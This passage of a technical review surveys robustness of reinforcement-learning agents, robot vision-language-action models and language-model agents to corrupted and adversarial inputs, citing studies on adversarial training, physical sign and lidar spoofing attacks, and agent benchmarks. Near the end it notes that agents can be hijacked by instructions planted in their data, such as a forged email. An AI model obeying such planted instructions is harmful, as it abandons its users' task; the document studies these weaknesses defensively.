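2. For each state it visits, search the perturbation set for the false observation that changes its action probabilities the most, as the MAD attack does.
3. Adjust the policy to raise the return and shrink that largest change.

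In symbols, training minimises

$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s), \pi_\theta(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $D$ measures the change in behaviour and κ sets the weight of the penalty. A policy that ignores its observations, like the coin-flipper, incurs no penalty at all, so too large a weight can ruin an agent. With κ = 1, the Hopper agent that Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained had a clean score of only 1,436, compared with 3,705 at a better setting.

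Steady behaviour doesn't help if the agent's plan is itself too risky for an agent with poor sensors. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, give the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather and the wide one in fog. To learn this, an agent has to experience the consequences of misjudging its position. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, provides that experience:

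1. Hold the adversary fixed, let the agent act on the false observations, and update the agent to earn more reward.
2. Hold the agent fixed and update the adversary to make the agent earn less, as in the SA-RL attack.
3. Repeat both steps.

The agent and the adversary each need their own practice runs, so ATLA takes about twice as much experience as ordinary training. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra runs by deriving the adversary from the agent's value estimates.

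Memory can help because an agent facing a fixed adversary is in a POMDP, where past observations provide useful information. In the small grid world where false positions had repeatedly led a memoryless agent into a trap, a controller with eight memory states earned close to the maximum reward. For the simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. The table shows each agent's clean score and its lowest score under random noise and five attacks.

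| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Against a critic-based attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
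| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Training against the relatively weak critic-based attack carried over badly to stronger attacks. On Hopper and Walker2d, the agent's worst score was lower than with ordinary training. Adding memory to ATLA raised the worst score on all four robots, but adding it to ordinary PPO made little difference. Combining memory, ATLA's adversary and the penalty did best on all four robots, which suggests that the penalty and the adversary fix different weaknesses.

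### What does training against an adversary cost?

Li, Lv and colleagues trained PPO agents only against an approximation of the strongest adversary, which made the agents much steadier but much less capable. The table compares them with ordinary agents and with agents trained by BARPO, a gentler method. Each row shows the median agent of 17, and the last column gives the lowest score under any of the attacks.

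| Robot | Training | Clean | Random noise | MAD | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,081 | 2,923 | 1,763 | 79 |
| | Adversarial | 2,101 | 2,058 | 2,225 | 1,001 |
| | BARPO | 3,684 | 3,692 | 3,437 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,662 | 4,628 | 4,507 | 336 |
| | Adversarial | 2,095 | 1,815 | 1,944 | 1,270 |
| | BARPO | 4,732 | 4,718 | 4,750 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary | 5,048 | 4,463 | 918 | −213 |
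| | Adversarial | 1,412 | 1,363 | 1,402 | 1,079 |
| | BARPO | 4,837 | 4,741 | 4,729 | 3,181 |
| Ant | Ordinary | 5,381 | 5,329 | 1,768 | −3,107 |
| | Adversarial | 1,709 | 2,026 | 1,839 | 1,648 |
| | BARPO | 5,024 | 4,979 | 4,843 | 2,825 |

The adversarially trained HalfCheetah agent kept 97% of its clean score under random noise, compared with 88% for the ordinary agent. But the ordinary agent still scored more than three times as high under noise (4,463 versus 1,363), so it is the better choice when sensors are expected to be noisy but no attacker is expected.

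Occasional attacks don't change that choice if only the average return matters. If a share $p$ of episodes is under the worst attack, the two HalfCheetahs earn the same on average when

$$5{,}048 - 5{,}261p = 1{,}412 - 333p$$

which gives $p$ = 0.74. The ordinary agent comes out ahead unless attackers interfere with about three-quarters of the episodes. An operator who has to avoid even one disastrous episode would weigh the scores differently.

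In theory, the best clean policy can also be the best robust policy, but training against the strongest adversary tends to get stuck before finding it. Li, Lv and colleagues argue that this adversary sharply lowers the value of every fragile policy, which leaves low-value regions between the good robust policies that small training steps can't cross. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor policy from about a third of the starting policies. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which an overly strong adversary can make the task unsolvable, so the agent gets no useful signal about which actions are better. Under either explanation, a weaker adversary should help.

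BARPO tests that prediction. Its adversary looks for the false observation that changes the agent's behaviour the most, rather than the one that reduces its reward the most. This change alone raised clean scores by 75% to 156% over pure adversarial training. Worst scores rose by 173% on Walker2d, 209% on HalfCheetah and 61% on Ant, but only 4% on Hopper. The complete method, whose results are in the table, also includes some ordinary training on clean observations.

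The ordinary training accounts for much of the recovery in clean scores. When Li, Lv and colleagues added it to pure adversarial training, HalfCheetah's clean score rose from 1,412 to 4,997, slightly above BARPO's 4,837, while its worst score stayed at roughly 1,090. The weaker adversary mattered more under attack, where BARPO scored 3,181. The comparison doesn't include ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty. In 2021, that method had already kept most of HalfCheetah's clean score and had a worst score of 4,806, though it didn't face the PA-AD attack. Training for robustness therefore doesn't always lower clean scores as much as pure adversarial training does.

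Even BARPO's gains carried over unevenly. BARPO trains agents against an adversary with the same objective as the MAD attack. The four agents kept 93% to 100% of their clean scores under MAD, but 36% to 66% under the most damaging of the other attacks. All these attacks had the same budget and changed the same inputs, so robustness to one attack can fail to carry over fully to another even when both of those match.

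### Do robust agents cope with ordinary changes to an image?

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that robustness to one kind of corruption may not carry over to another. It compares ordinary Atari agents, trained with a form of deep Q-learning, with agents trained by two robust methods. SA-DDQN penalises the network if a small perturbation could make a different action look best. RADIAL calculates upper and lower bounds on each action's estimated value under perturbation and penalises overlap between different actions' bounds.

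Korkmaz altered the images without using any information about the agents. The changes included rotations of a few degrees, shifts of one or two pixels, slight changes of perspective, blur, compression, and changes in brightness and contrast. Damage is the share of its clean score that an agent loses, measured from the lowest possible score in the game, so 1 means the agent drops to that lowest score. Each figure below is an average over ten runs.

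| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
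| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly every agent's performance collapsed, so the test was too harsh to distinguish between them, and these figures don't show that robust training makes agents more fragile. The test's settings came from an earlier experiment, where they had already devastated ordinary agents' performance. The one large difference favours robust training. In BankHeist, blur destroyed the ordinary agent's score but barely affected SA-DDQN's.

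The evidence for greater fragility comes from a separate experiment in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. Over a wide range of settings for brightness, contrast, rotation and compression, the ordinary agents lost less performance than the robustly trained ones. In the clearest example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent. An agent can therefore be robust to tiny pixel changes and still fail badly under a mild, ordinary change in brightness.

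Spatial frequency may explain both the brightness and the blur results. Fine-grained noise varies rapidly from pixel to pixel, so it has a high frequency, while a change in overall brightness has the lowest frequency possible. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, found that the smallest perturbations able to fool adversarially trained agents were concentrated at lower frequencies than those that fooled ordinary agents. An agent that has learned to ignore fine detail may rely more on broad patterns of light and dark. It should then cope well with blur, which removes fine detail, and badly with a change in brightness. This explanation can't be complete, because it doesn't account for RADIAL's collapse under blur in BankHeist.

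*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), a follow-up study on Atari, found that robust training replaced an agent's sensitivities with different ones that fluctuated more over time. This supports the idea that robust training introduces new weaknesses as well as removing old ones. However, the study is not an independent replication, and it measured the network's sensitivity rather than how much a brighter or rotated image lowers the score.

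### Does protecting the camera protect anything else?

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether BYOVLA, a defence built for visual corruption, also helps with other problems. BYOVLA finds parts of the image that distract the policy and paints over them with the help of other large models. They ran VLA models on LIBERO under 17 disturbances: six to the camera images, five to the robot's actions, three to the surroundings and three to the instruction.

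Adding BYOVLA to the π0 model protected it against some camera corruptions but had no measurable benefit for other channels. Across the six camera corruptions, success rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points. It rose by 22.3 points with dead pixels and 7.3 with Gaussian noise, but fell by 7.5 with colour changes and 4.2 when the image shifted. Across the 11 disturbances to other channels, the average gain was 0.0, with individual results between −1.8 and +1.1.

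Guo and colleagues' own method, also called RobustVLA, trains for several channels at once. (An unrelated method, also published as *RobustVLA* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to make VLA models more robust.) The training starts from recorded demonstrations and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a type of input corruption and apply it to the demonstration's images or instruction.
2. Train the model to produce the original demonstrated action anyway, since the task and the true state haven't changed.
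3. Find the small change to the demonstrated action that the model fits worst, and train on that altered action as well as on the original.

The choice in step 1 uses a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to decide which of several slot machines to play. At training step $n$, the rule picks the corruption ω with the highest value of

$$r_n(\omega) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n(\omega)}}$$

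Here $r_n(\omega)$ is how much corruption $\omega$ increases the model's training error, and $n(\omega)$ is how often the rule has chosen it. The constant α sets how strongly the rule favours rarely chosen corruptions. Training therefore concentrates on the most harmful corruptions but still includes the others.

The next table shows the published success rates averaged within each channel. "Random corruption" means training with randomly chosen input corruptions. "Inputs only" and "actions only" are versions of RobustVLA that use only the named half of its training.

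| π0 with | Clean (%) | Camera (%) | Actions (%) | Surroundings (%) | Instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0 | 62.6 | 44.5 | 74.8 | 80.9 |
| BYOVLA | 95.2 | 66.6 | 43.6 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| Random corruption | 94.8 | 69.9 | 44.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| RobustVLA, inputs only | 94.9 | 87.0 | 48.5 | 74.0 | 77.4 |
| RobustVLA, actions only | 96.0 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 74.9 | 80.4 |
| RobustVLA, complete | 95.5 | 90.0 | 53.3 | 76.9 | 88.5 |

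The complete method raised average success across all 17 disturbances from 62.6% to 76.6% and lowered clean success by only half a point. Random corruption improved the camera results by seven points but made the model worse at handling disturbed surroundings and reworded instructions. Guo and colleagues think the model overfitted to a few easy corruptions. Clean scores for all six versions lie within 1.2 points of one another, so a clean test would not have revealed these differences.

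Guo and colleagues conclude that robustness in one channel can benefit others, but the evidence is mixed. Training on corrupted inputs alone raised success under disturbed actions by four points, mostly because the model coped better with a constant bias in its movements. In the other direction, they cite a 20-point gain with dead pixels for the version trained only on disturbed actions. But that version lost 11 points when the image shifted, nine when it rotated and eight when its colours changed, so its average over all six camera corruptions was slightly lower than with no defence.

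*PerturBot* (2026) reports an even clearer separation. It fine-tuned π0.5 with three kinds of perturbation and scored each version on three measures of "grounding", apparently for vision, language and action. Each kind of training raised one measure by 0.23 to 0.25 and the other two by no more than 0.03. This suggests that each kind of training mostly fixed a separate problem, although the scores are not success rates under corruption.

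RobustVLA's large gains were mostly on disturbances included in its training, as were the gains that Fei and colleagues obtained by training on varied images. Guo and colleagues identify external force on the arm as one disturbance that was new to the model, and under it success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

The method also worked on a real robot arm. With 25 demonstrations per task, both π0 and RobustVLA succeeded in every undisturbed trial. On one task, disturbances across the four channels cut π0's success rate to 37.5% and RobustVLA's to 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 65% and 95%, so more data helped π0 but it still did worse than RobustVLA.

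### What can a test of one corruption say about others?

Strict inference from one corruption to another is possible only when the first test's perturbation set contains everything that the second corruption can produce. If $B_1(s)$ lies inside $B_2(s)$ for every state, an adversary limited to $B_1$ has fewer options, so

$$\min_{\nu \in B_2} V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) \le \min_{\nu \in B_1} V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$$

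where $V_{\pi\circ\nu}$ is the policy's value when adversary ν falsifies its observations. An agent's true worst-case value for a budget is therefore a floor under its average return for any random noise that stays within that budget. The lowest score that a tester's attacks achieve may lie above that floor.

Many ordinary image changes exceed the limits that attack tests usually set. Suppose a test lets an attacker change each pixel by up to eight of 255 brightness levels. Brightening the whole image by 20 levels exceeds that limit everywhere. A rotation of 1.4 degrees, the amount Korkmaz used in BankHeist, moves an object at the edge of an 84 × 84 image by about one pixel. If the object is white on a black background, some pixels change by nearly the full 255 levels. Passing the attack test doesn't guarantee any minimum performance under either change, even if both look harmless to a person.

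Only experiments can show whether robustness carries over to corruptions outside the tested set. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust training methods on several kinds of disturbance and found that the disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do best. ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty, designed for false observations, performed best on those and also on altered actions. A method that varies the robot's physical properties during training performed best on altered dynamics, as intended, but also on delays. Some of ATLA's advantage may come from longer training, since it trained for about five million steps and ordinary PPO for two million.

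Robustness to individual disturbances didn't protect agents against several at once. Chen, Hu and colleagues combined altered dynamics with other disturbances, such as delays or noisy observations, and tested the strongest method that learns by interacting with its environment and the strongest that learns from a fixed dataset. Both scored less than half of what they had scored without disturbances, a larger drop than any single disturbance caused.

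The size of a change to the image is also a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. The same researchers fine-tuned π0.5 to insert a battery into a computer mouse and measured how closely it followed recorded demonstrations in simulation. At the strongest settings, brightness altered the images about seven times as much as blur did, yet blur cut performance to a third of its clean level while brightness had almost no effect. By contrast, Korkmaz's SA-DDQN agent had tolerated blur in BankHeist, and an adversarially trained Atari agent had collapsed under a small change in brightness. A corruption that is harmless to one agent can disable another, so a tester can't rely on a different agent's results even to identify which corruptions are dangerous.

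## How closely do simulated corruptions match real sensors and real attackers?

In most tests, simulated corruptions don't match real sensors or real attackers very closely. Simulated noise usually leaves out the errors that a filter can't remove. Simulated attackers often edit numbers inside the agent's software, which few real attackers could reach. But the usual limit on the size of each change also excludes things that real attackers have done, such as making a car vanish from a laser scan. There is only limited evidence on whether robustness scores from simulation carry over to physical machines.

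### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Testers like independent Gaussian noise because it is easy to reproduce and a single number, the standard deviation, describes its strength. Each error is unrelated to the previous one and to the scene. Errors in real sensors rarely follow this pattern. A GPS receiver among tall buildings picks up reflected signals and may be wrong in the same direction for as long as it stays there. A miscalibrated gyroscope is always off by about the same amount. Fog degrades lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a loose cable can cause missing readings.

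Suppose a car measures its sideways distance from the centre of its lane ten times a second and steers by the average of the last ten readings. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, most of the error cancels, and the average has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.095 \text{ metres}$$

If the sensor always reads 0.3 metres too far to the left, the average of ten readings has the same error. The car steers until the average is zero, which puts it 0.3 metres to the right of the centre, and it stays there.

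Many real errors lie between these cases and drift slowly. If the correlation between errors $k$ readings apart is $\rho^k$, the average of $n$ readings has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho^k}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading. The table uses ρ = 0.9 for the drifting error.

| Type of error | Typical error of one reading (m) | Typical error of the average of ten (m) |
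|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.30 | 0.095 |
| Drifting | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Constant | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Filtering also makes the car react late to real changes, because the ten readings are on average 0.45 seconds old. The filter cuts error threefold when the noise is independent, but it does not reduce a constant bias. A developer who tuned the car on independent noise would therefore choose a longer filter than the real sensor justifies.

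Camera faults show a similar gap between easily simulated noise and structured errors. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) simulated several hardware problems. They tested π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller VLA model, on ten LIBERO tasks. They also tested SmolVLA on Meta-World, another set of robot-arm tasks.

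| Corruption | π0.5, LIBERO (%) | SmolVLA, LIBERO (%) | SmolVLA, Meta-World (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 43 | 58 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 13 | 28 |
| Water drops on the lens | 68 | 11 | 40 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 16 | 33 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 1 | 20 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 0 | 21 |

Gaussian noise lowered π0.5's score by only three points, while losing half the lines in the image lowered it by 88. A tester who used only noise would have concluded that the model was nearly immune to camera faults. But Gaussian noise isn't reliably a mild test, because it substantially hurt SmolVLA's performance and, on Meta-World, did more damage than water drops or the black square.

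Whether a defence appears to help can also depend on the type of noise. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues trained a separate network to repair images before they reach the robot's policy. With half the image lines missing, the network raised π0.5's success rate from 2% to 87%, but under Gaussian noise it lowered the rate from 87% to 79%. The result with missing lines is probably optimistic for real faults, since the network was trained on the same kinds of corruption used in the test.

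### What can an attacker reach?

A small limit on the change to each input is also convenient, because it takes one number to state and gradient attacks can search within it. But it describes an attacker who can alter the input very precisely but only very slightly. A sticker on a sign instead changes a few pixels a great deal and has to work from many distances and angles.

An attack tested on data from a real car can still be unrealistic. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three path-prediction networks on live data from an Audi Q8 at three road crossings. The car's software summarised each scene in 97 numbers, including the car's speed, the curve of the lane and the positions of nearby road users. The attack changed those numbers directly, on the assumption that the attacker had already bypassed the sensors.

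With clean inputs, every network predicted the car's position at the end of a 20-step path to within nine centimetres on average. A one-step gradient attack raised that error to between 1.9 and 3.0 metres, and a ten-step attack to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres. Under the ten-step attack, each of the three networks did best at a different crossing, and their average errors over the three crossings were all between 6.3 and 6.4 metres. These results don't really support Mohan and colleagues' conclusion that networks with similar scores on clean inputs can differ markedly in robustness. The stronger finding is that a tiny error on clean inputs doesn't rule out an error a hundred times larger under attack.

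The attack's budget is also hard to interpret, because it allowed a change of 0.05 to every number regardless of its unit. For a distance in metres, that is five centimetres. If the software records curvature in inverse metres, the same 0.05 turns a straight road into a bend with a 20-metre radius.

The experiment was open-loop, meaning the predictions never steered the car. It therefore can't show whether the car would have left its lane or recovered at the next reading. Mohan and colleagues leave closed-loop tests on a vehicle to future work. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on driving agents, calls open-loop tests insufficient and compares its agents in a closed-loop simulator.

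### Stickers on road signs

Attacks that work on research models often fail on commercial products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took published methods for hiding signs from cameras and tried them on four car models sold in the United States, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They tested 30 combinations of sign, attack method, car and the public sign-recognition model used to design the attack.

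The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Faulty reproduction can't explain the gap, because the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the research models. In the other two combinations the attack succeeded every time, although the original paper had reported a success rate below 20% for one of them. Success rates on research models were therefore poor predictors of these results, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

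Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to memory in the cars' software. Once a car recognises a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed every time the camera could read it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works at each with a probability of 90%, independently, it hides the sign throughout with a probability of only

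$$0.9^{10} = 0.35$$

Memory has the opposite effect on a fake sign, making the attack more likely to succeed, because the car has to recognise the sign only once. A fake that works at each moment with a probability of 10% has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of working at least once in ten moments. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks that had appeared to succeed roughly 50% to 90% of the time succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

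### Spoofing lidar on a moving vehicle

To *spoof* a sensor is to send it a false signal. Early work on lidar showed that a false signal can reach the sensor without fooling the software that interprets the scan. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers injected false laser returns without tailoring them to the perception software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system. None made the software detect an obstacle that wasn't there.

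More recent attacks have worked outdoors and on moving cars. In tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), reported in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a car carrying a lidar approached a pedestrian on a private test road at up to 60 km/h. Between 70 and 20 metres away, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time at every speed tested. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. Self-driving software wasn't controlling the car, so these runs measured only perception.

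The results for another lidar, with stronger built-in protection, show why such tests need a run without an attack. At 60 km/h and 20 to 30 metres, the attack's reported success rate was 50%, but the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance without an attack. If "success" means that the software missed the pedestrian, the attack made no visible difference there. Between 40 and 50 metres, however, the software missed the pedestrian every time under attack and detected them 70% of the time without one.

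Sato and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, at much lower speeds, on a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it failed to detect the mock car and hit it at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, a false wall made the vehicle stop for as long as the attack continued. These tests show that spoofing can change what a vehicle does, but they don't measure how often it would do so in traffic. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a real-world attack that disrupted a lidar-equipped robot's estimate of its position during a long journey.

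Deleting a car from a scan is a large change by any norm, so a simulated test that allows only tiny changes would not cover it, even though its simulated attacker has far more precise control than a real one at the roadside.

### GPS, drones and the rest of the vehicle

Evidence on GPS and drones comes mainly from *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. Forged GPS signals can usually control the reported position only to within metres, and many vehicles also use motion sensors, lidar or cameras to locate themselves. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. In one reviewed study, a forged-signal attack sent a car off the road by exploiting moments when GPS outweighed the other sensors. Projected light can make a drone's downward-facing camera register false movement, so the drone drifts, especially indoors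 or near the ground. Sound can disturb motion sensors, but only at close range and with precise alignment.

An attack that fools one component may not make the whole vehicle do something dangerous. A camera may still see a car that is missing from the lidar scan, but researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system that combines sensors. Filters also correct brief errors much better than sustained ones, as in the lane example. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo smooths other vehicles' paths before predicting their movements, and makes no prediction for objects that are barely moving. Testing the prediction network alone would leave out both safeguards.

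This is somewhat reassuring for vehicles built from separate modules, but the survey excludes systems in which one network maps sensor data directly to driving actions. VLA models are more like those systems, and they may have no separate tracker or filter to catch a false reading.

### Misleading an agent with true observations

An attacker may not need to falsify an agent's observations. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that pedestrians and other drivers can affect what a self-driving car sees only by acting in the world. The researchers trained opponents to attack in this way in games between simulated two-legged robots. Each victim received accurate readings of its own joints and its opponent's. The attacker could play against the victim any number of times but had no access to the victim's internal parameters.

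In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while one trained as an adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up and won by lying in positions that made the runner fall over. Its training took less than 3% as many steps as the runner's.

To test whether the adversary won by influencing what the runner saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. But the runner also needed that view in ordinary play, and without it lost 78% of games against a normal blocker, up from 47%.

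To test whether the strange postures worked just because the victims had never seen anything like them, Gleave and colleagues used opponents that moved at random or lay limp as a control. These won less than 1% of games in the blocking game and in sumo wrestling, so most victims coped well with merely unusual opponents. Random and limp goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out, but this result is hard to interpret because a goalkeeper also wins when the kicker misses.

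Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a newly trained adversary beat the improved runner at least as often as the original had beaten the old one. The new adversary won by tripping the runner, so the training may have fixed the original weakness and left a different one. No sensor test would reveal either weakness, because every observation was true. A clean score depends on the agent's opponents as well as on whether its sensors work.

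### A robot in a sensor blackout

Some simulations include lasting errors that depend on the robot's location. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) placed a simulated ground robot in a maze ten metres square. Inside certain zones, its camera went black or its lidar readings became very noisy. The work grew out of research on drones and other unmanned vehicles, but the experiments didn't include a drone.

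With a working camera, DreamerV3, which uses a learned world model, reached the goal in 90.8% of episodes and PPO in 71.6%. After retraining with blackout zones three metres square, they scored 86.4% and 71.0% with a working camera, and 80.6% and 69.2% when tested with zones of the same size. DreamerV3 still succeeded more often, but it kept 93% of its working-camera score while PPO kept 97%. A version of PPO with memory did worse than plain PPO in the blackout test, at 58.6%, even though remembering the maze ought to help a robot that suddenly can't see.

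The lidar tests show how a success rate can hide a safety problem. Each row of the table covers 100 episodes with a PPO agent.

| Training | Test | Reached goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Clean | Noisy zones, 7 m | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Noisy zones, 3 m | Clean | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Noisy zones, 3 m | Noisy zones, 7 m | 49 | 51 | 0 |

Training with noise nearly doubled the success rate in the noisy maze, but it also more than doubled the number of crashes. When its sensor failed, the agent trained on clean readings often stopped, while the agent trained with noise kept driving. It did so because the reward deducted one point for either crashing or running out of time, so guessing and crashing was penalized no more than stopping. For a physical robot, stopping is usually much better than hitting a wall. Wisniewski and colleagues call the riskier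 behaviour unacceptable where safety is critical.

### Do simulated and real results agree?

The most direct check would be to run the same policies under the same corruption in simulation and on a real robot. Two of the robot-arm studies nearly do this. In Fu and colleagues' simulations, π0.5 and StableVLA scored almost the same without corruption, and StableVLA lost about five points less than π0.5 under the harshest image corruption. On the real two-armed robot, corruption lowered π0.5's average score over four tasks from 82.5% to 48%, and StableVLA's from 60% to about 45%.

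The simulation correctly predicted which model would lose fewer points under corruption. It did not predict the 22-point gap between the models' clean scores on the real robot. Under corruption, StableVLA scored higher in simulation, but π0.5 scored three points higher on the real robot. The real tasks were different from the simulated ones, and there were so few real trials that the three-point difference could easily be chance.

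Guo and colleagues' robust training method also raised π0's success rate under disturbance, by an average of 14 points in simulation and by 55 points on one real task. Those disturbances affected the robot's actions and instructions as well as its observations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of corrupted observations.

Neither study can establish how well simulated robustness correlates with real robustness, because each tested only two or three models on the real robot and used different tasks there. On this limited evidence, a simulated test is more useful for checking whether a change makes a policy less fragile than for predicting how often the policy will succeed on a real robot with a faulty sensor.

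## What happens when language-model agents receive faulty or deceptive information?

Language-model agents succeed less often when they receive faulty or deceptive information. In two large tests from 2026, average success fell by between a fifth and about a quarter. Agents did worst when false information looked like an ordinary answer, because they rarely checked it. An agent's score with uncorrupted inputs predicted fairly well how it would rank against other agents on the same tasks with corrupted inputs, but it was a poor predictor of whether someone could hijack the agent by planting instructions in its data.

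### What such an agent observes

A language-model agent receives almost everything as text or images: the user's messages, notes and documents from earlier work, tool descriptions, tool outputs and sometimes screenshots. Tool outputs and screenshots are the closest equivalents of sensor readings, since they show the current state of a database, a calendar or a screen. A user's message is partly an instruction, so garbling it can change the agent's goal as well as its information.

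As with a robot, errors can build up. A wrong flight price leads the agent to book the wrong flight, and later steps depend on that booking. But an office agent can often check its information easily. A summary may contain a wrong figure while the original file still has the right one, and a tool that returned nonsense once may return the correct result the next time. A test of such an agent therefore also measures whether it checks the information it receives.

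Text has no natural perturbation budget, or limit on the size of a corruption, because deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract, while adding ten irrelevant pages may change nothing. Testers therefore classify corruptions by type instead of limiting their size. Text can also contain instructions. A false gyroscope reading can only mislead a robot about its own motion, but an attacker can use a forged email to tell an agent to abandon its task and do something else.

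### Ten models and twelve kinds of corruption

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks across several software applications, and scores each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers corrupted four kinds of input: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier, and the tool descriptions. They corrupted each in three ways, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information or introducing errors. With 12 combinations for each of the 25 tasks, each model ran 300 corrupted episodes per benchmark. A separate language model checked that every task could still be solved.

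| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → corrupted (%) | Share lost (%) | Toolathlon, clean → corrupted (%) | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7 | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8 | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4 | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5 | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1 |
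| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1 | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5 | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1 | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4 | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5 | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1 |

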